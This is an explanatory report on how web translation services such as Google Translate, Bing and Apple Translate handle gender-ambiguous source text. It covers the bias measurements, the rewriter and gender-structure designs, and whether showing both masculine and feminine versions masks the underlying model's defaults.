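# Gendered alternatives and disclaimers in web translation services, and whether they mask model bias

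## Why a translation service has to choose a gender

Some languages require speakers to state the gender of the person they are talking about, and others don't. Machine translation services such as Google Translate, DeepL and Microsoft's Bing Translator therefore often have to add a gender that the original text didn't give. For years they mostly used masculine forms, or forms that matched stereotypes about who does which job. Since 2018, Google has responded by showing feminine and masculine translations of some texts together. One objection is that this changes the display but may leave the underlying translation software unchanged.

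The Turkish sentence *o bir doktor* is a standard example. *Bir* means "a", *doktor* means "doctor", and *o* is a pronoun for any third person, man or woman. The usual English translation is "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor", and the Turkish gives no reason to prefer either. In *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*, Google product manager Kuczmarski (2018) used this sentence to announce that the Google Translate website would show both translations.

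Translating English *the lawyer* into Spanish requires choosing a gender for the noun rather than the pronoun. *El abogado* means a male lawyer and *la abogada* a female one. The article and the noun ending both show the gender, and adjectives must agree with them, so a tired lawyer is *cansado* or *cansada*. Both *o bir doktor* and *the lawyer* are gender-ambiguous sources, which are texts that mention a person without stating or implying that person's gender. A model's default translation is the single translation it gives for such a text when nobody has requested a gender.

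### Which languages force the choice

Linguists usually sort languages into three groups by how much gender their grammar marks (Lardelli, Dill and colleagues, *Sparks of Fairness*, 2024). Grammatical gender languages, such as German, Spanish and French, assign every noun to a class and mark gender very often. Notional gender languages, such as English, mark it in pronouns and in some nouns, like "mother". Genderless languages, such as Turkish, mark it only in nouns of that kind. *Translate With Care* (2025) calls the English type "natural gender" and counts Finnish, Persian and Indonesian as genderless along with Turkish.

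"Genderless" describes a language's grammar, and speakers of these languages can still state a person's gender. Basque has no grammatical gender or gendered pronouns, but *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) lists Basque words for "aunt" and "grandfather", separate words for a male and a female schoolteacher, and first names that Basque speakers associate with men or with women.

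A translator has to add gender when the target language marks it somewhere that the source language doesn't:

| From | Into | What the translator must supply | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | English | the gender of the pronoun | *o bir doktor*: he / she is a doctor |
| English | Spanish | the gender of article, noun and adjective | the lawyer: *el abogado* / *la abogada* |
| Basque | Spanish | the same, from a source without gendered pronouns | *abokatua*: *el abogado* / *la abogada* |
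| Spanish | English | usually nothing, apart from a few words such as *su* | *su libro*: his / her book |

In the opposite direction the information disappears: "he" and "she" both become *o* in Turkish.

Some target languages force the choice more than others. English has singular "they", so a translator can render *o bir doktor* without choosing a gender, though some readers will take the sentence as a plural. Avoiding gender is harder in Spanish. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The professor helped the kid", where the established Spanish forms are *profesor* or *profesora* and *niño* or *niña*. The forms that avoid both genders, *profesore* and *niñe*, are recent coinages, so a service that uses ordinary Spanish has to choose a gender twice in this sentence.

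### How one form becomes the default

A neural translation model is a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers come from training. In the classic method, the model trains on sentences paired with human translations. Kuczmarski put Google's training material at hundreds of millions of translated examples from the web. For each position in the translation, the model computes a probability for every possible next word, given the source sentence and the words already written. Training then adjusts the internal numbers to make the word the human translator used more probable.

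Since *o* doesn't indicate whether to use "he" or "she", the probabilities depend on the other words and on how often each pronoun appeared with them in training. Suppose 70 of every 100 English translations of sentences like *o bir doktor* in the training text used "he" (an invented figure). A well-trained model will give "he" a probability of about 0.7. But the service shows only one translation, normally built from the most likely words, so "he" appears every time. A moderate lean in the training text can therefore become a fixed rule in the output. A model "chooses" a gender only in this sense. According to Kuczmarski, Google's old single translations leaned masculine for words like "strong" and "doctor" and feminine for "nurse" and "beautiful".

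Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, have partly replaced the older translation models. Savoldi and colleagues explain that they learn mostly from text in single languages and much less from translated pairs. But they too write by predicting likely words. In February 2025 Savoldi and colleagues gave DeepL and Google Translate two Finnish sentences with the neutral pronoun *hän*, and both services returned "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) tested three open language models, all built on Llama 2 from 2023, on English sentences that refer to a worker only as "they". In the Italian translations, between 75% and 86% of the job titles with a detectable gender were masculine.

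### The 2018 count

*Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Prates, Avelar and Lamb, 2018) reports the best-known measurement of the default. The researchers put each of 1,019 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics into a simple sentence like "he/she is an engineer" in 12 languages that leave the gender open. They translated the sentences into English through Google's API, the interface software uses to request translations, and counted the pronouns in the results. The paper gives both April and August 2018 as the date of the test.

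Over all languages and jobs, 58.9% of the translations had a male pronoun, 11.8% a female one and 15.9% a neutral one. In the rest, about 13%, the count found no pronoun. The averages conceal large differences:

| Source language | Female (%) | Male (%) | Neutral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | 3.8 | 88.4 | 0.0 |
| Armenian | 10.0 | 82.0 | 0.7 |
| Swahili | 14.0 | 76.6 | 0.0 |
| Estonian | 17.4 | 72.2 | 0.5 |
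| Japanese | 0.0 | 66.9 | 24.4 |
| Turkish | 2.7 | 62.8 | 18.7 |
| Hungarian | 34.3 | 58.3 | 0.0 |
| Finnish | 34.4 | 56.6 | 0.0 |
| Chinese | 6.0 | 51.7 | 24.3 |
| Yoruba | 1.2 | 48.2 | 38.4 |
| Bengali | 16.8 | 37.8 | 25.6 |
| Basque | 0.4 | 5.5 | 58.6 |

Basque is the exception, perhaps because its test sentence contained no pronoun. The results also varied by type of job. In science, technology, engineering and mathematics, 71.6% of the translations were male and 4.2% female, compared with 49.6% and 23.3% in healthcare.

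Many of these jobs are done mostly by men, so Prates and colleagues did not demand an even split of pronouns. They called the service biased only if its share of male pronouns exceeded the actual share of men in the work. By their figures, women made up 35.9% of US workers, averaged over the occupations, three times the 11.8% share of female pronouns. The comparison is a little harsh, because the 11.8% is a share of all the sentences, including those translated without a gender. Without those, the female share rises to about 17%, still less than half the share of women in the workforce.

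Other weaknesses are harder to correct for. US employment figures are an odd benchmark for Yoruba or Malay. The Hungarian word for "nurse" in the paper's example, *ápolónő*, contains *nő* ("woman"), so "she" is the right translation. Nouns like this may explain some of Hungarian's high female share. These weaknesses don't threaten the main result, because its margin is far too wide.

Prates and colleagues put their paper online on September 6, 2018, and Google announced its paired translations three months later. Google cited no study, and Prates and colleagues wrote that they could not know whether theirs had influenced the change.

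### What the user sees

Google describes two displays on its current help page. For some gender-neutral words, phrases and sentences, the user gets a feminine and a masculine translation, each with a label, under the message "Translations are gender-specific". This report calls such a pair gendered alternatives. The translations appear in alphabetical order of their labels, so in English "feminine" comes before "masculine". The gender that comes first can vary with the language of the labels. The German labels *männlich* ("male") and *weiblich* ("female"), for example, would put the masculine translation first. For languages without an alphabet, Google uses the language's standard indexing order. Users who save one translation save both.

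Google explains that the other message, "Gender-specific translations are limited", means there may be only one translation, for a single gender, where several would be possible. Users learn that the version on the screen may not be the only correct one, but they don't get the alternative. This message is a disclaimer, a notice that a translation is gender-specific or that other versions may exist. A disclaimer can accompany gendered alternatives, as the first message does, or replace them.

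The service may also show no message. The user then sees a single translation with "he" and, without some knowledge of the source language, cannot tell whether the original specified that gender.

Google has revised its page *Get gendered translations* since April 2024. The earlier version described the feature as available in a web browser, and its opening line referred to words and phrases. The opening line now also refers to sentences, and the page no longer includes the remark about browsers.

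### The layers of a service

"Google Translate" refers to several pieces of software, so a statement about how it handles gender can be true of only some of them.

The model, at the bottom, turns the source text into a default translation. Google runs more than one model. In December 2025 it began using its Gemini language model for text translation in the app and on the web, at first in the United States and India and between English and nearly 20 languages. Engadget's *Google Translate now offers Gemini-assisted translations* describes a menu, seen by some iPhone users, with a "Fast" mode and an "Advanced" mode that uses Gemini. *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】* (石井, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Android app in Japan had a similar switch between "Advanced" and "Classic", which was not yet available on the web or on iPhones. Two people who enter the same sentence on the same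 day may therefore be using different models.

The next stage is post-processing, which is any step that changes, adds to or filters the model's translation before the user sees it. Google Research's *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* describes the 2018 design, in which a final step decides, after the model has run, whether the user gets two gendered versions or the single default.

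The web page or app then displays the result with its labels and notices. Some of the choices it offers don't concern gender. For example, Sheets (2026), in *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates*, announced "alternatives" in the Translate app with advice on when to use each, but the announcement is about idiom and tone and doesn't mention gender.

Companies use the API to build translation into their own websites and programs, bypassing the translation website. Google Cloud's *Google translation offerings* lists a basic edition that runs Google's standard neural model and an advanced edition that adds a language model for translation. Google Cloud states in a help text last updated in August 2026 that customers can't get multiple translations of a word through the API because only the website has that feature. The statement doesn't mention gender,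 though a feminine and a masculine form are two translations of a word.

Prates and colleagues used Google's API, and so did Murillo and colleagues when they tested Google in 2026. For three Basque services, Murillo and colleagues instead collected the output by hand from public web pages. A count of masculine forms from the API describes what Google's software customers receive, but it doesn't show how often a visitor to the website would have seen both versions.

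### What "masking" means

From here on, "masking" means reducing the bias that users or testers see without changing the model's own gender choices. "Bias" can mean adding any gender the source left open, favoring one gender across many texts, or getting wrong a gender the source specified.

Suppose a model translates 100 ambiguous Turkish sentences and writes "he" in 90 of them and "she" in 10. The company adds a post-processing step that shows both versions for 60 of the sentences, 54 from the "he" group and 6 from the "she" group. The website now shows "he" alone for 36 sentences and "she" alone for 4, but a tester who gets the model's default through the API still finds 90 masculine translations. Among the sentences that the website shows in only one version, "he" still outnumbers "she" by nine to one.

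The word "masking" implies nothing about motive, and masking does not necessarily do much harm. If every reader saw both versions of every ambiguous text, the model's bias would hardly matter to them. It matters more when a program publishes the single version the API returns. A fall in visible bias does not prove masking, because the company may have improved the model in the meantime, and Google has introduced new ones. To establish masking in a particular service, a tester would have to run the same texts through the model and the finished page at about the same time, and find that bias had fallen on the page but not in the model.

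## How services produce masculine and feminine versions

A service can get masculine and feminine versions directly from its translation model, or it can edit the model's output. Google, Microsoft and Apple have described four designs in enough detail to follow step by step. Google's first design and Apple's both retrain the translation model. Google's second design and Microsoft's rewrite the finished translation without changing the model. This difference matters to whether a service masks model bias, because editing the output can't change which gender the model produces by default.

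### Google in 2018: requesting each gender from the model

For single English words, Google added gender labels to its dictionary so the service could look up both *abogado* and *abogada*. Sentences required a more complex system, which Google Research described for Turkish-to-English translation in December 2018. *Gender-Aware Natural Language Translation* (Kuczmarski and Johnson, 2018) had given a more technical account two months earlier.

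When a user enters *o bir doktor*, a neural network called a classifier decides whether the text is gender-neutral. A list of neutral pronouns would catch this sentence but not *Biliyor mu?* ("does he know?" or "does she know?"), because Turkish often omits the pronoun. Small changes in spelling also matter. *Ondan* can mean "from him" or "from her", while *on-da* means "at 10". Google therefore trained the classifier on thousands of Turkish examples that human raters had judged. Google Research estimated that about 10% of the Turkish texts users entered were ambiguous. The classifier runs before the translation model and doesn't change it.

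The next step does change the model. Google's engineers sorted the training examples by looking for words such as "she", "his" and "mother" in the English translations. In the Turkish-English collection that Kuczmarski and Johnson used as an illustration, 1.34% of the examples had only masculine words, 0.48% only feminine words, 0.08% both and 98.10% neither. The engineers then put a token, an extra symbol that the model processes like a word, in front of the Turkish sentences with gendered translations, using 2MALE for masculine examples and 2FEMALE for feminine ones. Because there were fewer feminine examples, the engineers repeated them more often in training. Otherwise the model might have produced masculine translations more reliably than feminine ones.

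After this training, the system can use the token to request a masculine or feminine translation. For *o bir doktor*, it sends the sentence to the model three times, once with the masculine token, once with the feminine token and once with no token. The first two requests return "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". The third returns the default translation, which at Google had historically been "He is a doctor".

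So the retrained model had a new ability, but it still produced a default translation when given no token. Kuczmarski and Johnson called this the "conventional, e.g., gender-biased, translation". Retraining may have shifted that default slightly in either direction, but neither account includes counts of its pronouns before and after.

The last step is a filter. It checks that the feminine translation is feminine, that the masculine one is masculine, and that the two are identical in everything except gender. "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" pass. The following pair, from Google's own examples, fails:

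- Yuan, did he really say those words?
- Yuan, did she actually say those words?

Both translations are good, but one has "really" where the other has "actually", so the user gets only the default.

This filter is the main reason the system showed both versions for only about 60% of eligible texts. Researchers call that figure recall, and it corresponds to coverage, the share of gender-ambiguous texts for which a service shows alternatives. The model itself produced the requested gender 99% of the time, but it wrote each translation separately and had learned masculine and feminine translations from different examples, so the two versions could differ in wording for reasons unrelated to gender.

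Suppose a sentence has five places where two English wordings are about equally good, and the masculine and feminine translations match at each place 90% of the time. They will match at all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Longer sentences have more such places, so a strict filter will reject more of them. A looser filter would have raised coverage, but the service would then have described men and women in different words.

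If 10% of Turkish texts were eligible and the system covered 60% of those, about 6% of all Turkish texts came back in two versions.

### Google in 2020: rewriting the finished translation

Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, reported that the first design missed up to 40% of eligible texts and was hard to extend to more languages, because each new source language needed its own classifier and labeled data. Google still used that design for English to Spanish, which it launched in April 2020, but introduced a different method for translating Turkish and three other languages into English.

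The new method starts from the ordinary translation, which for *o bir doktor* might be "He is a doctor". The system checks whether a gender-neutral source has produced a gendered translation. Here it has, so a component called a rewriter changes the translation to the other gender, producing "She is a doctor". The system then checks that the two sentences differ only in gender. Because the rewriter has learned to change only the gendered words in a finished translation, it is unlikely to make unrelated changes, such as replacing "really" with "actually".

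Johnson wrote that the method needs no classifier for the source language. Grammar largely explains why. Turkish has no gendered pronouns, so the gender of "he" or "she" in an English translation usually has no counterpart in the original. Some Turkish sentences do indicate gender, however. *GATE X-E* (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2024) gives the example *Annem zaten kararını verdi*, "My mom has already made her decision". *Annem* means "my mom", so "her" is correct and the system should not change it. Johnson did not explain how Google's check recognizes such cases.

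Replacing "he" with "she" is easy, but "her" has two masculine equivalents. It becomes "him" in "I called her" and "his" in "her book". A simple swap of the pronouns in "She is a doctor and her patients like her" therefore gives four candidates:

- He is a doctor and his patients like him.
- He is a doctor and his patients like his.
- He is a doctor and him patients like him.
- He is a doctor and him patients like his.

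Google used a language model to pick the most probable candidate. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its words. "Him patients" is very rare in English text, so the last two candidates get low probabilities. "Like his" is less likely than "like him" at the end of this sentence, so the first candidate has the highest probability. The same method determines whether "his" should become "her" or "hers" when a masculine sentence is made feminine.

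A program that analyzes grammar could also make this choice. *NeuTral Rewriter* (2021) describes one that does so when replacing "her" with "them" or "their". Johnson preferred a language model because it can learn from plain text, whereas a grammar analyzer needs labeled sentences in each language.

Google used the language model to prepare training data. It took a large collection of English sentences, swapped the pronouns and kept the most probable candidate for each, producing millions of masculine and feminine pairs. It then trained the rewriter on these pairs in both directions. The rewriter is a transformer, the standard kind of neural network for translation, with only one layer. In Johnson's tests it produced the requested gender 99% of the time.

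These steps are post-processing and don't change the translation model. The model still produces "He is a doctor", and the rewriter adds "She is a doctor". If the check misses a gender-neutral source or the final comparison rejects the pair, the user sees only the model's default translation.

Johnson reported an average precision of 97%, meaning that the system was right in 97 of every 100 cases where it showed two versions. Precision doesn't measure how many eligible texts the system missed, and Johnson gave no recall figure for the new method. Johnson reported only a relative "bias reduction" of at least 90% for the three added languages and did not describe the test sentences.

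The same approach can produce neutral English. In *They, Them, Theirs*, Sun, Webster, Johnson and colleagues (2021) trained a model to rewrite gendered sentences with singular "they". They trained it without human-labeled data, and fewer than 1% of the words in its output were wrong.

### Microsoft in 2023: candidates, grammar and a score

Rewriting is harder in Spanish than in English because a change of gender can affect articles, nouns and adjectives at once. Microsoft introduced a system for this in March 2023, for translation from English in Bing. *Bing's gendered translations tackle bias in translation* (2023) describes the system, and *GATE* (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Microsoft researchers on a new test set, gives more detail.

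Microsoft gives the example "Let's get our lawyer's opinion on this issue." The ordinary model translates it first, perhaps as *Pidamos la opinión de nuestro abogado sobre este asunto*, with a male lawyer. The system then uses coreference analysis, which works out which words refer to the same person, to find people whose gender the English leaves open. No "he" or "she" refers to the lawyer here, so the lawyer's gender is open. In "The lawyer met her driver at the hotel lobby", the analysis links "her" to the lawyer, so the lawyer must be a woman and only the driver's gender is open. The system also searches the translation for words that mark a person's gender.

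Next it builds candidates using a lookup table that supplies the other gendered form of each word that has one. Four words in the Spanish sentence do, namely *la*/*el*, *nuestro*/*nuestra*, *abogado*/*abogada* and *este*/*esta*. Combining these forms gives 16 sentences, nearly all of them ungrammatical, and grammar rules then remove the ungrammatical ones. *La* agrees with *opinión* and *este* with *asunto*, so neither may change, while *nuestro* and *abogado* must change together. That leaves the original and one new version, with *nuestra abogada*.

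Often several candidates remain. For example, "I'd rather be a nurse than a lawyer" has two job titles for one speaker, and each title can be masculine or feminine in Spanish. A check for agreement between neighboring words may not exclude a candidate that pairs *enfermera* ("female nurse") with *abogado* ("male lawyer"). The system therefore uses a translation model to score how probable each candidate is as a translation of the English. It chooses the most probable one, but if none scores close to the original translation, it shows only the original.

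The translation model does not change in this design either, but its bias can affect the result. A model that strongly associates lawyers with men will give *nuestra abogada* a low score, so the feminine version is less likely to appear. The system may therefore work worst for the jobs with the strongest stereotypes. Rarrick and colleagues did not test this job by job, but they found that rewriting from masculine to feminine was less accurate than the reverse. They attributed the gap to the scoring model's masculine bias, which makes it score a wrong candidate highest more often.

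### What the GATE test found

GATE contains roughly 2,000 English examples each for Spanish, French and Italian. Linguists who were native speakers of the target languages collected or wrote them, with a translation for every combination of masculine and feminine forms. Each example mentions at least one person whose gender is unspecified in English but marked in the translation. The linguists aimed for difficult and varied sentences, so the set doesn't represent what people usually type into a translation service.

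In the main test, Rarrick and colleagues gave their rewriter the linguists' translation in one gender and compared its output with the linguists' translation in the other. They counted a rewrite as correct only if the two matched exactly. Precision is the share of attempted rewrites that were correct, and recall is the share of all the sentences that the system rewrote correctly.

| Target language | Direction | Precision | Recall |
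|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | feminine to masculine | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Spanish | masculine to feminine | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| French | feminine to masculine | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| French | masculine to feminine | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Italian | feminine to masculine | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Italian | masculine to feminine | 0.91 | 0.32 |

The rewriter was rarely wrong when it produced an alternative, but it produced a correct feminine version for only 27% to 40% of the masculine sentences. Masculine-to-feminine rewriting matters most in practice because default translations are mostly masculine.

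Recall was low partly because the test, to imitate the speed limits of a live service, counted every source sentence of more than 20 words as a miss. This rule can explain only some of the misses. Among examples with one ambiguous person, at most about 20% of the Spanish set and 12% of the French set were that long, yet French had the lowest recall. To explain the higher recall for Spanish than for French, Rarrick and colleagues pointed to the larger supply of good English-Spanish training data, which gives a better scoring model.

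They also tested the whole process, including translation, on 200 of the English sentences. Human annotators judged the Spanish results from Microsoft's system and from an unnamed online service that also offered two versions. Precision was 0.97 for Microsoft and 0.96 for the other service, but recall was 0.41 and 0.14. Some of the sentences were about people in general, for whom Spanish traditionally allows a masculine form. On the sentences where the speaker would probably know the person's gender, recall rose to 0.50 and 0.21. Microsoft designed the test and had used it during development, which may have favored its system. Still, the test shows that a service can have high precision and miss most of the ambiguous sentences it receives.

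Rarrick and colleagues recorded two errors by Google Translate on March 6, 2023. For "The director was astonished by the response of the community", it gave only one translation, with a male director. For "I'd rather be a nurse than a lawyer", it gave two translations, but the word for "nurse" was feminine in both.

### Apple: both forms in one translation

Two versions are not enough when a sentence mentions two people of ambiguous gender. In *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024) give the example "The secretary was angry with the boss." They write that earlier systems could offer only a male secretary with a male boss, or a female secretary with a female boss. This leaves out the two mixed pairings, including the stereotypical one of a female secretary with a male boss.

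With *n* ambiguous people there are 2ⁿ versions: four for two people, 16 for four. Generating them separately would be slow. The researchers, most of them at Apple, trained a model to write a single translation that contains both forms wherever they differ:

(El secretario | La secretaria) estaba (enojado | enojada) con (el jefe | la jefa)

They call each bracketed pair a gender structure. Their general notation for a translation with *k* such structures is:

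*y*ₛ = *y*₁ … (M₁ | F₁) … (Mₖ | Fₖ) … *y*ₘ

Each *y* on the right is a word that stays the same, and M and F are the masculine and feminine forms of a phrase that changes.

The model also links each structure to a person in the English sentence, the first two to "secretary" and the third to "boss". Without these links, the three choices would give eight sentences, half of them ungrammatical, such as *El secretario estaba enojada con el jefe*, where a masculine secretary has a feminine adjective. The links leave only the four valid versions, so a user who makes the secretary female gets both *La secretaria* and *enojada*. The model writes the shared words only once, so they can't differ between versions, which avoids the mismatches that Google's 2018 filter had to catch.

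The model learns the links from its attention weights. As a translation model writes each word, it assigns a weight to every source word, and the weights add up to 1. Models have several sets of these weights, called heads. Garg and colleagues chose one head and trained it to put its weight on the right person. In the output, special markers show where a structure begins, where the masculine form ends and the feminine one starts, and where the structure closes. The training uses the middle marker. Its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is:

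L = L(translation) − (λ / *k*) × Σ log P(*m*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)

L(translation) is the usual penalty for giving the correct next word a low probability. The sum runs over the *k* structures. In structure *i*, *m*ᵢ is the position of the middle marker, *a*ᵢ is the source word for the person it describes, and P(*m*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) is the weight the chosen head gives to *a*ᵢ at position *m*ᵢ. λ sets how much the links count compared with the translation.

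In the secretary sentence, *k* is 3. If the head gives the correct person a weight of 0.9 each time, the average penalty, before multiplying by λ, is about 0.11. If it instead gives "boss" a weight of only 0.1 for (*el jefe* | *la jefa*), the average rises to about 0.84, so training pushes more weight toward "boss". When translating a new sentence, the trained model links each structure to the source word with the highest weight.

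Ordinary training data doesn't contain gender structures, so the researchers built a process to add them. One model finds the people in the English sentence whose gender is ambiguous. Another turns the existing human translation into an all-masculine and an all-feminine version. The process merges these into one structured translation, and a further model links each structure to a person. Microsoft's pipeline is similar, but this process runs before training, so the trained translation model doesn't need a rewriter.

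When used as a rewriter, Apple's process found far more alternatives on GATE than Microsoft's system had. Garg and colleagues reported masculine-to-feminine recall of 69% for Spanish, 73% for French and 59% for Italian, compared with 40%, 27% and 32% for Microsoft's system. Precision was lower, most clearly in Italian, at 79% against Microsoft's 91%. Apple's process also had the advantage of preparing data in advance, without a user waiting for a response.

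The main results come from testing the finished translation model on GATE combined with sentences that state a person's gender, so the test also penalized alternatives where there should be none. The researchers measured bias by scoring the masculine and feminine versions against human translations with BLEU, a standard measure of overlapping wording. The gap between the two scores shows how much better the system handles one gender. An ordinary model, which gives the same translation for both comparisons, had a large gap in favor of masculine forms.

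| English into | Precision of alternatives (%) | Recall of alternatives (%) | Gender gap, ordinary model | Gender gap, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 86.7 | 87.5 | 8.6 | 0.8 |
| Spanish | 94.3 | 92.0 | 10.4 | 1.0 |
| French | 87.3 | 86.7 | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| Portuguese | 92.2 | 94.4 | 12.5 | 1.1 |
| Russian | 80.7 | 77.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Italian | 93.7 | 89.4 | 11.6 | 3.2 |

General translation quality barely declined. On a separate test, BLEU scores were unchanged for German and Spanish and fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points for the other languages. The links were correct for 91% to 95% of the structures.

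The recall figures here are based on a looser standard than Microsoft's, because they count whether the model offered alternatives at all. The individual gender structures matched the human ones much less often, with precision between 38% and 62%. Much of this low precision is probably due to different wording, since a good translation with a different noun counts as a mismatch. When the researchers supplied the human translation and used their process only to add the structures, precision was 79% or higher in every language they tested with their specialized model.

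Apple's design changes the translation model more deeply than Google's 2018 tokens did, because the model writes both forms as part of ordinary translation. But it can still lean toward one gender. The general quality test required a single translation, so Garg and colleagues kept whichever form had the higher probability under the model. They measured the quality of these translations but did not report how often the masculine form was kept. The small gender gaps in the table therefore show that the model writes both forms about equally well, but not which form it would produce if it gave only one.

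Apple does use the method in a product. *Improving How Machine Translations Handle Grammatical Gender Ambiguity*, a page from Apple's machine learning group, states that it powers the "grammatical gender" feature of the Translate app, which arrived with iOS 17. The app highlights gendered words, and users tap them to choose a form, according to MacStories' *Is Apple’s Translate App Still Getting Lost in Translation?*

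### Rewriting and requests with large language models

Large language models can do several of these jobs without special training. In a 2024 study of translation into English, Rarrick and colleagues gave GPT-4 a source sentence, its translation and detailed instructions, and asked for all-feminine, all-masculine and all-neutral versions. When only pronouns marked gender and the original translation used one gender throughout, 96% to 99% of the rewrites exactly matched the human version. When nouns like "sister" were involved, generally 50% to 80% did.

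Two Turkish sentences show why nouns are so much harder. Both are ordinarily translated as "He asked his sister if she would visit." One uses *kardeşine*, which means a sibling of either sex, so "sister" could also be "brother" or "sibling". The other uses *kız kardeşine*, which specifies a sister. A rewriter given only the English could not distinguish the two, so it has to compare the English with the Turkish and work out whom each pronoun refers to.

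*FairQE* (2026) describes a research system for judging translation quality that has a similar rewriting step. It prompts a language model to replace gendered words or phrases and leave everything else unchanged, including word order and punctuation. If that is impossible, the model must return nothing. Google's 2018 filter enforced much the same rule after the translations were generated.

Microsoft now lets software customers request masculine or feminine translations. Its June 2026 announcement, *Azure Translator API Version 2026‑06‑06 (GA)*, lists gender controls for translation with large language models. Customers can also choose Microsoft's standard neural model, but the documentation describes the gender controls only for language models such as GPT-5.1. The earlier preview documentation, *Translate (2025-10-01-preview)*, gives an example in which a program sends "Doctor is available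 next Monday" and asks for a female and a male Spanish version. It gets back one sentence with *la médica* and one with *el médico*.

Microsoft's option to request a gender resembles Google's 2018 tokens, but the customer's program has to recognize that the text is ambiguous, and the documentation describes no filter that compares the wording of the two results. If the program requests no gender and the target language has no neutral term, Microsoft lists the expected gender as "Random" but doesn't define the term. A model whose choices vary can still favor one gender. A requested gender also overrides the source, so a text about a man comes out feminine if the program requests "female".

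DeepL instead asks the writer what they meant. Its Clarify feature, launched in March 2025, uses DeepL's own large language model to find ambiguities and ask about gender, idioms, abbreviations and date formats (DeepL, 2025). In *How we made Clarify*, engineer Simon Lenz called translation and questioning "two separate processes that are independent of one another". DeepL trained models to recognize when to ask, but the account doesn't mention any change to the gender that the translation model picks before the user answers.

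Google's current method is less clear. The announcement of the switch to Gemini doesn't mention gender, and Google's help page doesn't describe the software behind the labels. Google may still run the 2020 rewriter on Gemini's output, or it may have replaced the rewriter along with the model.

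## The case for showing both versions

The Google, Microsoft and Apple teams' main argument for gendered alternatives is that a single translation of an ambiguous text has to add a detail the writer never gave. Microsoft gives the example "Let's get our lawyer's opinion on this issue." The English doesn't indicate whether the lawyer is a man or a woman, so a translation with a male lawyer and one with a female lawyer "would both be valid".

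### Why a better model can't remove the guess

The full argument has four steps:

1. The source text doesn't contain the person's gender.
2. No model can recover information that isn't there, however accurate or fair the model is. Training gives it statistics about lawyers in general, but nothing about the lawyer in this sentence.
3. A single translation that states a gender is therefore a guess.
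4. Showing both valid translations makes the guess unnecessary.

Microsoft's *GATE* paper (2023) calls the guess "arbitrary gender marking". The source gives no reason for the guess, but the guesses still follow a pattern. Google Research wrote that translation systems "tend to pick gender choices that reflect societal asymmetries". Better training could break this pattern, but the model would still have no way to determine whether a particular lawyer is a man or a woman.

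A good test of the argument is a hypothetical model with no pattern, which writes "he" for half of all ambiguous sentences and "she" for the other half, whatever the job. Suppose 100 people use it to translate a Turkish sentence about someone in a mostly male job, and 90 of them have a man in mind and 10 a woman (invented figures).

| What the service shows | Users who mean a man but see only "she" | Users who mean a woman but see only "he" | Total without the right version |
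|---|---|---|---|
| Always "he" | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Each gender half the time | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Both versions every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The balanced model fails half its users, five times as many as the model that always writes "he". In general, if *w* is the share of users who mean a woman and *f* is the share of translations that the model makes feminine, the share of users who get the wrong gender is:

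*w*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *w*)*f*

When *f* is one half, the result is one half for every value of *w*. A model that always picks the more common gender makes fewer errors, but all of them affect the less common one. No value of *f* eliminates errors unless every user means the same gender. If a balanced model chose separately for each person in a sentence, it would get both genders right a quarter of the time in a sentence about two people, and all three right an eighth of the time in a sentence about three.

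Johnson built this reasoning into Google's measure of bias in 2020, defining bias as "making a gender choice in the translation that is unspecified in the source". By that definition, the balanced model is as biased as one that always writes "he", because both choose a gender in every ambiguous sentence. Google's bias reduction score is the percentage by which such choices fall, so a service that cuts them from 90% of the time to 45% scores 50%.

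Johnson reported that, for Turkish, Google's first design reduced bias by 60% and the rewriter reduced it by 95%. The 60% is close to the first design's recall, as one would expect if the measure counts every text shown in two versions as free of bias. But the measure doesn't depend on which gender appears in the remaining single translations, so they could all say "he" without lowering the score.

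A single translation need not be a guess if the target language has a neutral form. For Turkish *o*, Rarrick and colleagues accept "she", "he" and "they" as valid translations, so their argument supports showing three versions in English. But the neutral version can be ambiguous. "She gave her her umbrella" becomes "They gave them their umbrella", which could describe two groups of people. The researchers didn't use neutral translations as starting points in their rewriting tests because singular and plural "they" were too hard to tell apart. Some words also lack a common neutral equivalent. Turkish *yeğen* means a nephew or a niece, and few English speakers would say "nibling".

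### Two harms from a single translation

Garg and colleagues, the mostly Apple team, use terms from earlier AI fairness research to name two kinds of harm that occur when a system gives only one translation and users can't change its gender.

Representational harm occurs when a translation repeats a stereotype about a group. If "the nurse" always becomes *la enfermera*, readers keep seeing nursing presented as women's work. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some users than for others. A male nurse who translates his job application into Spanish gets feminine forms that he has to correct, possibly in a language he can't read, while a female nurse gets a usable application.

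Over many texts, the balanced model would present as many male nurses as female ones, which would largely end the representational harm. But half the nurses would still get the wrong form, and none of them could predict when. Gendered alternatives address both problems by showing readers that the nurse could be a man or a woman and letting each user choose the version that fits.

Showing both versions works only if they treat men and women alike. If the lawyer were "brilliant" in the masculine version and "diligent" in the feminine one, the pair would introduce a new stereotype. Garg and colleagues require the versions to differ only in gender, because other differences "can potentially encode bias". Their system also offers only masculine and feminine forms, so a nonbinary user who wants neither still gets poorer service. The researchers partly acknowledge this by listing the lack of gender-neutral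 translations among their limitations.

### Adding a layer without retraining

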